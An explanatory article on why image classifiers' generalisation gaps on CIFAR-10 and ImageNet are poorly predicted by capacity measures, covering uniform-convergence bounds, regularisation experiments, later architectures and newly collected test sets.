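# Generalisation gaps of image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and why capacity measures predict them poorly

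## Test error, training error and capacity measures

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Its generalisation gap is the difference between its error rate on new images and its error rate on the images it learned from. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers (weights, or parameters) that a training procedure sets by gradually reducing the network's mistakes on labelled examples. Statistical learning theorists have long tied the size of the gap to capacity, which is roughly how many different labellings of the data a class of functions could fit. Large networks can fit almost any labelling of their training images, so the classical results guarantee nothing about them, yet many of them classify new images well.

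Most research on this mismatch uses two public datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made CIFAR-10 by labelling part of a collection of 80 million tiny images. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes (six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle). The training set has 50,000 images and the test set has 10,000, with 1,000 test images per class.

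ImageNet is much larger than CIFAR-10. ImageNet (2017) lists 1,281,167 training images for its classification data, which has not changed since 2012. These are divided into 1,000 classes of 732 to 1,300 images each. There are also 50,000 validation images, 50 per class, and 100,000 test images. The organisers did not release the test labels, so "test error" on ImageNet nearly always means error on the validation images. Random guessing gives an error of 90% on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on ImageNet.

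### Three kinds of error

Training error is the share of the training images that a network misclassifies. Test error is the share it misclassifies among images not used in training. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) also defines the true error, which is the probability that the classifier mislabels a new example from the distribution that produced the data. The true error can't be observed because that distribution is unknown.

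Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, define the generalisation gap as the absolute difference between true error and training error. Experimenters have to use test error instead of true error, as Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues (2018) explain in *Generalization Error in Deep Learning*. In practice, the gap is therefore test error minus training error, in percentage points of misclassified images.

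In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a small version of Inception on CIFAR-10. Inception is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture. They trained it without explicit regularisation, meaning weight decay, data augmentation and similar additions that limit overfitting. The network reached 100.0% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy, a gap of 14.25 points.

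A classifier can have a small generalisation gap and still have a high test error. A network that guesses at random is wrong on about 90% of both the training and test images in CIFAR-10, so its gap is about zero.

### How precisely a test set measures true error

Langford treats each test image as the flip of a biased coin, where the bias is the classifier's true error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value, then gives for m test images, with probability at least 1 − δ,

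|true error − test error| ≤ √( log(2/δ) / (2m) )

where log is the natural logarithm. At 95% confidence δ is 0.05. The right-hand side comes to 1.4 percentage points for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and 0.6 points for the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The true error of the Inception network above therefore lies between about 12.9% and 15.6%.

These margins are wider than necessary for accurate classifiers, because the measured error rate varies less when errors are rare, and Hoeffding's inequality does not account for this. Langford recommends an exact calculation with the binomial distribution, which shrinks the margin to about 0.4 points for a network that misclassifies 5% of 10,000 images.

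Both calculations need independent test images and a classifier that was fixed before its makers looked at those images. The second condition is doubtful for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, since researchers have used the same test images for years while choosing between designs. Some groups have collected new test sets to find out how much this reuse matters.

### Uniform convergence and the finite-class bound

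The same formula does not work for training error, because training selected the network for its performance on those images. Suppose someone flips 1,000 fair coins ten times each. About one of them should land heads every time, and a person who picks that coin for its record and judges it by those ten flips will greatly overestimate its chance of landing heads.

Uniform convergence is the classical solution to the problem. A class of functions has this property if, with high probability over the draw of a large enough training set, training error is close to true error for every function in the class at once. The two errors are then close for whichever function the training procedure selects.

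For a class H with a finite number |H| of functions the proof is short. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, describes it as Hoeffding's inequality plus a union bound:

1. Fix one function in advance. The probability that its training error on n images falls short of its true error by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²).
2. The probability that at least one of the |H| functions falls short by that much is no larger than the sum of the separate probabilities, |H| · exp(−2nε²). This is the union bound.
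3. Set that sum equal to δ and solve for ε.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H then satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √( (log|H| + log(1/δ)) / (2n) )

The square-root term is a penalty for choosing among several functions. It grows with the logarithm of their number and shrinks as the training set grows. According to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), most generalisation bounds similarly add a complexity term to the training error, and this term usually falls with the square root of the sample size.

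Any network on a real computer belongs to a finite class, since the machine stores each weight in a fixed number of bits. With M weights and Q possible values for each, the class has at most Q^M members, the count that *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) gives for networks with quantised weights. The Inception network of Zhang and colleagues has 1,649,402 weights. At 32 bits per weight, Q is 2^32, and

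log|H| = 1,649,402 × 32 × log 2 ≈ 36.6 million.

The confidence term log(1/δ) adds only 3 at 95% confidence. With n = 50,000, the penalty is √(36.6 million / 100,000), or about 19.1. The bound on the network's true error is therefore about 1,910%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. The measured test error was 14.25%.

### Vacuous bounds

A bound on test error can be true but vacuous, meaning that it is no lower than the error of random guessing. On CIFAR-10, random guessing has an error of 90%, so any bound of 90% or more is vacuous. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) gives an example with two classes, 10,000 training images and a classifier with about a million weights, each either +1 or −1. The bound adds a penalty of about 5.9 to the training error. With a million images the penalty would be 0.59, which is still above the 0.5 error of random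 guessing.

The obvious changes do not make the Inception bound useful. Storing each weight in a single bit lowers the penalty only from 19.1 to 3.4. With 32-bit weights, the penalty would not fall to the observed gap of 14.25 percentage points until the training set reached around 900 million images. A sharper bound for functions with zero training error drops the square root and the factor of two, leaving (log|H| + log(1/δ))/n. It is tighter than the first bound only when log|H| is small compared with n, and for this network it is about 730. For the first formula to give a penalty below 90% with 50,000 images, specifying the network would have to take fewer than about 117,000 bits, or 0.07 bits per weight instead of 32.

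Langford proves that for any sample size and any number of training errors, there is a learning problem on which a bound of this type is nearly exact. Better algebra alone would therefore not tighten the bound much. A tighter bound has to use further information, for instance about the images, the training algorithm or the weights that training reached.

### VC dimension and parameter counting

When the weights can take any real value, the class of functions is infinite, so counting its members no longer gives a useful measure of capacity. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces the count. A class of two-way classifiers shatters a set of points if, for every possible labelling, some member of the class gets all the labels right. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in a plane shatter some sets of three points but no set of four, so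 their VC dimension is 3. The Natarajan dimension generalises the VC dimension to problems with more than two classes, such as CIFAR-10.

According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, the central theorem of the field is that a hypothesis class has the uniform convergence property if and only if its capacity in this sense is finite. The guarantee weakens as capacity grows.

The number of weights is a common measure of capacity, but it can fail completely. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the family of sine curves sin(αx), which has a single parameter α and infinite VC dimension. For neural networks, the measure is fairly good. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) gives an upper limit on the VC dimension that grows, up to logarithmic factors, in proportion to the number of weights and to the square of the number of layers. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic)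 Neural Networks* (2017) notes that the dimension is typically at least the number of weights. A uniform bound therefore needs at least as many training examples as weights to fall below 100%. The small Inception network has 33 weights for every training image.

None of this refutes the theorems. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that a guarantee covering every possible data distribution requires low capacity. A model class without that guarantee may still do well on photographs of cats and trucks. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly concludes that worst-case counting is mathematically sound but too coarse for deep learning.

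### Tight bounds and correct rankings

A capacity measure is a number that researchers compute without held-out data and expect to rise with the generalisation gap. VC dimension and parameter count are two examples. Papers also use the terms "complexity measure" and "generalisation measure". *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) allows such a measure to depend on the trained weights, the optimiser and the training data, but not on a validation set. This definition also covers the size of the weights and the sensitivity of the training loss to small changes in them.

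A capacity measure can be used to bound a network's generalisation gap or to rank networks by the size of their gaps, and it can do one well and the other badly. Suppose three networks have gaps of 10, 12 and 14 points. A measure that gives them penalties of 1,900, 1,950 and 2,000 points ranks them correctly but is vacuous as a bound, because a gap cannot exceed 100 points. Valid bounds of 50, 45 and 40 points would be informative about each network but would rank the three in reverse order.

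The usual score for a ranking is Kendall's τ. Each pair of networks scores 1 if the measure and the gap rank it in the same order and −1 if they rank it in opposite orders, and τ is the average score over all pairs. It is 1 when the two orderings agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when the measure and the gap are unrelated.

Zhang and colleagues trained the four networks below on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation or weight decay, and all four reached 100.0% training accuracy. This example uses parameter count as the capacity measure. A fully connected network, unlike a convolutional one, links every unit in a layer to every unit in the next.

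| Network | Weights | Generalisation gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 49.49 |
| Alexnet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 23.93 |
| Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 14.25 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 47.61 |

Among Alexnet, Inception and the three-layer network, Inception has more weights than Alexnet but a smaller gap, so that pair counts −1. The three-layer network has more weights and a larger gap than either of the others, so the other two pairs count +1 each. The sum over the three pairs is 1, which gives τ = 1/3. Including the one-layer network adds three pairs, all in the wrong order, and τ drops to −1/3. Since one extra network can change the sign of τ, a τ computed from only a few networks is not very reliable.

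Parameter count also cannot predict how training changes a network's generalisation gap, because it depends only on the architecture. When Zhang and colleagues added random cropping and weight decay to the training of the Inception network, its gap fell from 14.25 to 10.95 percentage points, but it still had 1,649,402 parameters.

### The kinds of evidence

Measurements of trained networks show how large the generalisation gaps are, and so what a capacity measure has to predict, but they do not isolate causes. Controlled experiments change one thing, such as the labels or the width of the network. They can refute a measure, because a measure that stays the same while the gap changes cannot explain the change.

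Computed bounds show what can be guaranteed for a particular trained network. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds* produced the first non-vacuous ones for networks with more weights than training examples, and *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) extended them to ImageNet by compressing the networks. By contrast, *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves limits on how well any bound can work in the overparameterised setting. These results hold only under their assumptions, which may not fit networks trained on photographs.

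Large comparative studies test how well capacity measures rank networks by generalisation gap. Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and evaluated over 40 measures on them. Such studies can show which measures track the gap across the sampled networks, but they are less able to show why, because a setting such as batch size may change both the measure and the gap even if the measure has no effect on the gap.

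## Measured gaps on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues trained a small Inception network and a fully connected network with three hidden layers on CIFAR-10. The networks differ in size by only 5% and both fit every training image, but the generalisation gap is 14 percentage points for Inception and 48 for the fully connected network. Neither size nor training error accounts for this difference.

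Much simpler methods behave the same way. Zhang and colleagues also fitted CIFAR-10 with a kernel method, which labels a new image using a weighted sum of its similarities to all the training images. They found the weights by solving a system of linear equations, which brought the training error to exactly zero. The test error was 46% when they computed similarities from raw pixels, and 17% when they first passed the images through a convolutional network with 32,000 random, untrained filters. Both versions have one weight per training image for each class and differ only in how the images are represented, so counting weights would not predict the 29-point drop in the gap. Convolution probably suits photographs because an object looks much the same wherever it is in the picture.

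### Regularisers on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues also switched two regularisers on and off. Random cropping trains the network on a slightly different window of each picture every time, and weight decay shrinks all the weights a little at every training step. The table gives the generalisation gap, in percentage points, for each combination they reported. Training accuracy was at least 99.8% in every run, so these gaps are almost equal to the test errors.

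| Network | Neither | Weight decay only | Cropping only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 14.25 | 13.97 | 10.69 | 10.95 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 18.00 | 17.00 | – | – |
| Alexnet | 23.93 | 22.64 | 20.16 | 18.68 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 47.61 | 46.65 | – | – |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 49.49 | 49.41 | – | – |

Cropping reduced the gap of both convolutional networks by three to four points. Weight decay reduced it by 1.5 points at most, and slightly increased it for the Inception network with cropping. That increase of 0.26 points is too small to be meaningful, since chance alone moves the measured error by about 0.6 points at this error rate. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network for each small batch of training images, is not designed as a regulariser, but removing it from Inception increased the gap by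 three to four points.

All of these effects are small compared with the 33-point difference between Inception and the three-layer network. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for a small gap. They kept that conclusion in the 2021 republication, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*.

### Regularisers on ImageNet

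The regularisers matter far more on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues used Inception V3, from which they had derived the small network. They could switch off weight decay, data augmentation (such as random cropping and random changes of brightness and colour), and dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero during training. In the top-5 columns, an image counts as correct if its class is among the network's five highest-scoring guesses.

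| Regularisers in use | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Top-5 test accuracy (%) | Top-5 gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, dropout and weight decay | 92.18 | 77.84 | 14.34 | 93.92 | 5.29 |
| Augmentation only | 92.33 | 72.95 | 19.38 | 90.43 | 8.74 |
| Weight decay only | 90.60 | 67.18 | 23.42 | 86.44 | 13.56 |
| None | 99.53 | 59.80 | 39.73 | 80.38 | 19.62 |

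A regulariser can narrow the gap by raising test accuracy or by lowering training accuracy, but higher test accuracy is much more useful to anyone using the network. Augmentation alone cut the gap by 20.35 points, of which 13.15 came from higher test accuracy and 7.20 from lower training accuracy. Weight decay alone cut it by 16.31 points, but more than half of that, 8.93 points, came from lower training accuracy.

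Adding dropout and weight decay to augmentation hardly changed training accuracy and raised test accuracy by 4.89 points. No run used augmentation and dropout without weight decay, so the table does not show how much of this gain is due to dropout.

Augmentation probably helps most because it adds information that the 1.28 million images lack. For example, it trains the network on many slightly darker or shifted copies of a photograph of a dog, all still labelled as a dog. Weight decay only limits the size of the weights and adds no information about images.

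Zhang and colleagues also argued that a better architecture brings larger gains than regularisation. They compared the unregularised Inception V3, which reached 80.38% top-5 accuracy, with Alexnet, which reached 83.6% in the 2012 ImageNet competition. This comparison only weakly supports their claim, because Inception did worse than the older Alexnet until regularisation raised its top-5 accuracy by 13.5 points.

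An experiment on privacy confirms how much augmentation matters. *White-box vs Black-box* (2019) trained a ResNet-101, a 101-layer network with shortcut connections that let signals skip layers, on half of ImageNet and held out the other half. The experimenters then tried to guess which images the network had trained on. Their simplest method guesses "training image" whenever the network classifies the image correctly. With equally many images from each half, the share of correct guesses depends only on the generalisation gap:

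share of correct guesses = ½ · training accuracy + ½ · (1 − test accuracy) = ½ + gap/2

The guesses were right 76.3% of the time for the network trained without augmentation, 69.5% with mild flipping and cropping, and 65.4% with stronger cropping. These correspond to gaps of about 53, 39 and 31 points. The gaps are larger than those of Inception V3, no doubt partly because the network was trained on only half the images.

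### Training and test accuracy of later networks

Papers that introduce a new architecture usually report its test accuracy but not its training accuracy. Papers on membership inference, the guessing game just described, are more likely to report both, because the attack gets easier as the gap grows. Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, complained that even in their field few papers reported both, and that some of the attacked networks had gaps above 35, 50 or even 80 points, which makes them useless in practice.

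Most rows of the table below come from Rezaei and Liu. The two ResNet-18 rows are from *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026). The transformer row is from *Long Range Arena* (2020), a benchmark for networks that process long sequences. A transformer relates every element of its input to every other element and has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours.

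| Dataset | Network | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Alexnet | 91.80 | 77.22 | 14.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 99.43 | 93.89 | 5.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 100.00 | 95.46 | 4.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 99.97 | 89.06 | 10.91 |
| CIFAR-10 as a sequence of grey pixels | Transformer | 69.45 | 42.44 | 27.01 |
| ImageNet | Inception V3 | 87.91 | 79.98 | 7.93 |
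| ImageNet | Xception | 87.77 | 80.70 | 7.07 |
| ImageNet-100 (100 of the classes) | ResNet-18 | 80.90 | 76.40 | 4.50 |

On CIFAR-10, the gap for good convolutional networks has fallen to about five points, a third of the small Inception network's gap in 2016. The transformer row doesn't fairly represent transformers on images, because the benchmark feeds them each image as a sequence of grey pixels. Under the same grey-scale conditions and without augmentation, a Wide ResNet (a ResNet with more filters per layer) reached 89.21% test accuracy. Replacing the transformer's input layer with a small convolutional one raised its test accuracy from 42.44% to 75.32%.

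Networks with the same architecture can have very different gaps. The gaps in the two ResNet rows for CIFAR-10 differ by a factor of two. Inception V3 has a gap of 7.93 points here and 14.34 points in the fully regularised run of Zhang and colleagues. Differences in training or in how each group measured accuracy could explain this. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) gives a more controlled comparison of 216 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, all with the same 32-layer layout. Changing the type of normalisation, the learning rate and similar settings produced gaps from 6 to 13.5 points and test accuracies from 83% to 93.5%. Depth seems to matter little, since the gap of ResNets on CIFAR-10 did not grow with added layers in *On Compatible Generalization Bounds of Deep Residual Networks* (2026).

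*When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations* (Chen, Hsieh and Gong, 2021) compares ResNets, vision transformers (ViTs) and MLP-Mixers trained on ImageNet with only basic augmentation. A ViT cuts the picture into patches and relates the patches to each other. MLP-Mixer also works on patches, but combines them with fully connected layers. The paper reports training loss, a measure of error that training minimises, rather than training accuracy.

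| Network | Weights (millions) | Training loss | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 0.86 | 78.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 | 0.65 | 74.6 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 59 | 0.45 | 66.4 |

Like the two CIFAR-10 networks at the start of this section, ResNet-152 and Mixer-B/16 have almost the same number of weights as each other. The Mixer fits the training images better, but its test accuracy is 12 points lower. When Chen and colleagues trained it with a different optimiser, its training loss more than doubled, to 0.97, and its test accuracy rose by 11 points, to 77.4%.

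### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Test accuracy alone gives an upper bound on the gap, because training error cannot be negative and so the gap cannot exceed the test error. A network with 99.6% test accuracy has a gap of at most 0.4 percentage points.

*DINOv3* (2025) reports 99.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a vision transformer with about seven billion weights. The model was trained on other images, and then only a linear classifier was fitted to its outputs for the CIFAR-10 training images. According to *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025), the original vision transformer had already reached 99.50% after training on a much larger dataset, and the difference of 0.1 points is only ten test images. Transformers do worse on CIFAR-10 without extra images. *Powerful Design of Small Vision Transformer on CIFAR10* (2025) cites 80% for a plain small transformer and 96.41%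 for one with added convolutions.

On ImageNet, progress has been slow since 2022. Yu et al., in *CoCa*, reported 91.0% accuracy for a network trained on captioned web images and then fine-tuned (trained further) on ImageNet. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) reached 91.1% with a similar approach and a new optimiser called Lion. In May 2026, the leaderboard in Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026) still ranked CoCa first, but it omitted the Lion result.

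Higher figures exist but are hard to rely on. *OmniVec* (2023) lists 92.4% for a network trained on images, video, sound and other data. Its successor, *OmniVec2* (Srivastava and Sharma, 2025), gives 93.6% in one passage and 89.3% in another. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% for a network with a frozen body and a newly trained linear classifier, and calls this the state of the art for such networks.

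Networks trained only on ImageNet's 1.28 million images are several points behind. *Deformba* (2026) reached 85.4% in 300 passes through the data, while the best such network in the Lion experiments reached 84.87% three years earlier.

| Dataset | Network | Extra training images | Test accuracy (%) | Largest possible gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small transformer with convolutions | no | 96.41 | 3.59 |
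| CIFAR-10 | DINOv3, linear classifier | yes | 99.6 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet | Deformba-B | no | 85.4 | 14.6 |
| ImageNet | BASIC-L, fine-tuned, with Lion | yes | 91.1 | 8.9 |

### Choices that change the measured gap

The training accuracy that software logs tends to be lower than the one used to define the generalisation gap, so a gap computed from it can even be negative. The software usually averages accuracy over a whole pass through the data, while the weights are still changing, and measures it on cropped and distorted images with dropout switched on. Test accuracy is measured on undistorted images with the finished network. Mixup makes the problem worse because it blends two images and their labels, so the blended image has no single correct class. Running the finished network once over the original training images gives the correct training accuracy.

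**Early stopping.** Zhang and colleagues recorded both the best test accuracy during training and the final one. On ImageNet, the network with weight decay alone peaked at 72.57% and ended at 67.18%, and the network without any regularisation peaked at 63.16% and ended at 59.80%. They saw no such decline on CIFAR-10. They call the ImageNet gain only a potential one, because finding the best stopping point requires the test images. A fair estimate would need a separate set of images for that choice.

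In standard training, the target probability for the correct class is 1. Label smoothing takes a small share of that probability and spreads it evenly over all classes. With a smoothing strength of 0.1 and ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the targets are 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the others.

The usual training loss is cross-entropy, which for ordinary labels is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Against the smoothed targets, even a network that matches them perfectly has a loss of

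−0.9001 · log 0.9001 − 999 · 0.0001 · log 0.0001 ≈ 1.01.

With ordinary labels, the same outputs have a loss of −log 0.9001 ≈ 0.11. If the network's test loss on ordinary labels is 0.9, the gap in loss is therefore −0.11 when the training loss is computed with smoothed labels and +0.79 when it is computed with ordinary ones. The error rate does not depend on this choice, although smoothing can still change the error rate by changing what the network learns.

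When a model is pre-trained on other data, it is unclear which images count as its training set. The largest vision transformer in the Lion experiments has 1.88 billion weights and was pre-trained on JFT-3B, a Google collection of about three billion images. It has nearly 1,500 weights per ImageNet training image, but only 0.6 per image if the pre-training images are included. Classical theory would treat these two ratios very differently.

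Some networks can classify ImageNet images without being trained on ImageNet, by matching images to class names. CoCa classified 86.3% of the validation images correctly this way, and 91.0% after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, such a network has not been trained on either the training or the validation images, apart from any that were in its pre-training data, so its generalisation gap should be close to zero. Fine-tuning most likely widens the gap, even though it lowers the test error.

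**Error or cross-entropy.** The error rate depends only on whether the correct class has the highest score. Cross-entropy also depends on how confident the network is, so a single confident mistake can raise it a lot. An example adds 0.69 to the loss if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. Error and cross-entropy can therefore move in opposite directions.

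*A Full-Pipeline Framework* compares two ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. One was trained in the standard way and the other with a privacy method that adds random noise to the training updates. The private network had a smaller accuracy gap (28.0 points against 37.6) and higher test accuracy (67.7% against 62.3%). But it also had higher test cross-entropy (2.02 against 1.68) and a larger cross-entropy gap (about 1.81 against 1.68). The two gaps rank the networks in opposite orders, so a capacity measure can match only one of the rankings.

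Some ImageNet images show several objects or carry a wrong label. In the Lion experiments, a ViT-B/16 scored 80.12% on the original validation labels and 85.46% on ReaL, a corrected set of labels for the same images. Correcting the test labels alone can therefore reduce a network's apparent gap by about five points. Kisel et al. (2026) later relabelled 625 of the 1,000 classes in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* and concluded that measured performance depends critically on label quality. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) found that new test images also shift measured accuracy.

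### Small gaps with high test error

The generalisation gap equals the test error when a network fits every training image, so the two are easy to confuse on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, training error is often around 10%, which makes the gap about 10 percentage points smaller than the test error.

In the table of later networks, the ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100 has the smallest gap, at 4.50 points. It also misclassifies 23.6% of the test images. The ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 has a gap more than twice as large and a test error of 10.9%. Part of that difference is down to the datasets, since 100 classes are harder to tell apart than ten, but the same thing can happen to a single network during training. *A Full-Pipeline Framework* lists the accuracies of its standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 after different numbers of epochs, or passes through the training data:

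| Epoch | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.63 | 37.62 | 5.01 |
| 50 | 67.82 | 48.14 | 19.68 |
| 100 | 71.39 | 48.74 | 22.65 |
| 110 | 99.02 | 61.64 | 37.38 |
| 200 | 99.98 | 62.34 | 37.64 |

Between epochs 10 and 200, the generalisation gap grows more than sevenfold while test error falls from 62% to 38%, so choosing the classifier with the smaller gap would mean choosing the less accurate one.

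Networks with nearly the same test error can also have very different gaps. In *Long Range Arena*, two efficient variants of the transformer, Linformer and Reformer, scored 38.56% and 38.07% on the test images of grey-scale CIFAR-10. Linformer fitted 97.23% of its training images and Reformer 68.45%, so their gaps are 59 and 30 points.

In the Lion experiments, a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet with Lion had a higher training error than the same network trained with AdamW, a standard optimiser, but it also had a higher test accuracy (77.44% against 75.48%). Its generalisation gap was therefore smaller by more than 1.96 points. Even a measure that predicted both gaps exactly would not give either test error without the training error.

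## Newly collected test sets

Researchers have compared classifier designs on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for more than a decade. Keeping the design with the lowest test error favours designs that did well on those images partly by chance, so published test errors may be too low and published generalisation gaps too small.

Hoeffding's inequality can allow for testing many networks on the same images if people choose all the networks before they see any test result. For t networks, the union bound turns log(2/δ) into log(2t/δ). On 10,000 images, the 95% margin grows from 1.4 points for one network to 2.3 points for a thousand and 3.0 points for a million. In practice, researchers look at one result before they design the next network. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the later networks then depend on the test images and the guarantee no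 longer holds.

### Rebuilding the two test sets

Benjamin Recht and three colleagues at Berkeley checked for this problem by collecting new test images, as they report in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. For CIFAR-10, they went back to the 80 million tiny images and traced each CIFAR-10 picture to its search keyword so that they could match the mix of keywords within each class. The most common keyword for aeroplanes is "stealth bomber". One author took the role of the original student labellers and picked about 9,000 candidates, and a second removed the unclear ones. They then drew 2,000 images with the original mix of keywords and removed near-duplicates of existing CIFAR-10 images to create CIFAR-10.1.

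For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues collected photographs from Flickr, the source of the original images, that were uploaded in a similar period. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given class. The grids included some original validation images, and at least ten workers judged each picture. A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it. Recht and colleagues then chose ten new pictures per class so that their selection frequencies matched those of the originals. These 10,000 pictures form ImageNetV2.

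### Three possible causes of a drop

Let S be the original test set and D the distribution it came from, S′ the new test set and D′ its distribution, and L the error of one network. The increase in error splits into three parts:

L(S′) − L(S) = [L(D) − L(S)] + [L(D′) − L(D)] + [L(S′) − L(D′)]

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which reuse has made the original test error too low. The second is the distribution gap, the effect of any systematic difference between the two collections. The third is the sampling gap, the effect of randomly drawing these particular new images. Recht and colleagues call this the "generalization gap", but it is not the gap between test and training error, because it involves no training images.

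The sampling gap is smaller than the measured accuracy drops, which were 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 11 to 14 on ImageNet. With 10,000 new images, the gap is at most about one point at 95% confidence and two points at 99.99%. With the 2,000 images of CIFAR-10.1, it is a little over one point at 95%.

| Dataset | Classifier | Original test accuracy (%) | New test accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
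|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (no trained filters) | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG with batch normalisation | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with learned augmentation | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | Alexnet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Inception V3 | 78.0 | 66.1 | 11.9 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
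| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

The ranking hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 network stayed first, and on ImageNet PNASNet fell from first to third, behind networks with almost the same accuracy. A straight line predicts the new accuracy well from the old one:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

The fitted error on the new test set, in percent, is 3.7 + 1.69 × the original error for CIFAR-10 and 9.2 + 1.11 × the original error for ImageNet.

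### Why the slope matters

The most accurate networks are mostly the newest, so their designers had the most earlier test results to learn from. If those results had led to heavy overfitting, a one-point gain on the original test images would correspond to less than one point on new images, and the slope would be below 1. Instead, the 95% intervals for the slope are 1.63 to 1.76 on CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 on ImageNet.

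This argument does not rule out all overfitting. As Recht and colleagues acknowledge, if reuse had inflated every network's accuracy by the same amount, the line would shift without changing its slope. A harder test set also tends to raise the slope by itself, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and this could mask mild overfitting. For example, if every network made 1.69 times as many mistakes on the new images, the slope would be exactly 1.69.

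Recht and colleagues used cross-validation to check more directly whether settings had been overfitted to the original CIFAR-10 test images. They divided the training set into five parts, held out each part in turn, and trained on the other four plus the original test set. Overfitted settings should do worse on the held-out parts. A VGG network scored 93.5% to 94.0% on them, against 93.6% on the original test set, and two stronger networks scored slightly higher than they had on the original test set. Tuning the settings of a VGG network on CIFAR-10.1 itself raised its accuracy there only from 85.3% to 85.8%.

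They offer two explanations for why reusing the test sets did so little harm. Researchers may in effect follow a rule that protects a test set by letting only clear improvements on the best earlier result influence later work. The networks people actually test may also be few and similar, so uniform convergence could hold on the test set for those networks even though it fails for the set of all possible weights.

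### Test-set reuse on Kaggle and in controlled experiments

The accuracy drop on a newly collected test set always combines the adaptivity gap with the distribution gap. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) avoided this by studying 120 competitions on Kaggle, a machine learning contest website. Kaggle splits each test set into a public part, which scores entries during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. The split is usually random, so the two parts have the same distribution. Public and private scores agreed closely, and any overfitting among the best entries was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most exceptions had tiny test sets or non-random splits.

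*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined hyperparameter searches with recorded validation and test performance and found no such overfitting in about 60% of them.

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measures the effect of this practice using 36,000 trained models, 7,200 of them on CIFAR-10. Each of eight CIFAR-10 architectures had 30 runs, and each run trained networks with 30 random hyperparameter settings. The paper compares the network in each run that did best on a validation set with the one that did best on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points, less than the ordinary variation between runs (a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.29 points). On CIFAR-10.1 the two choices did equally well, within noise.

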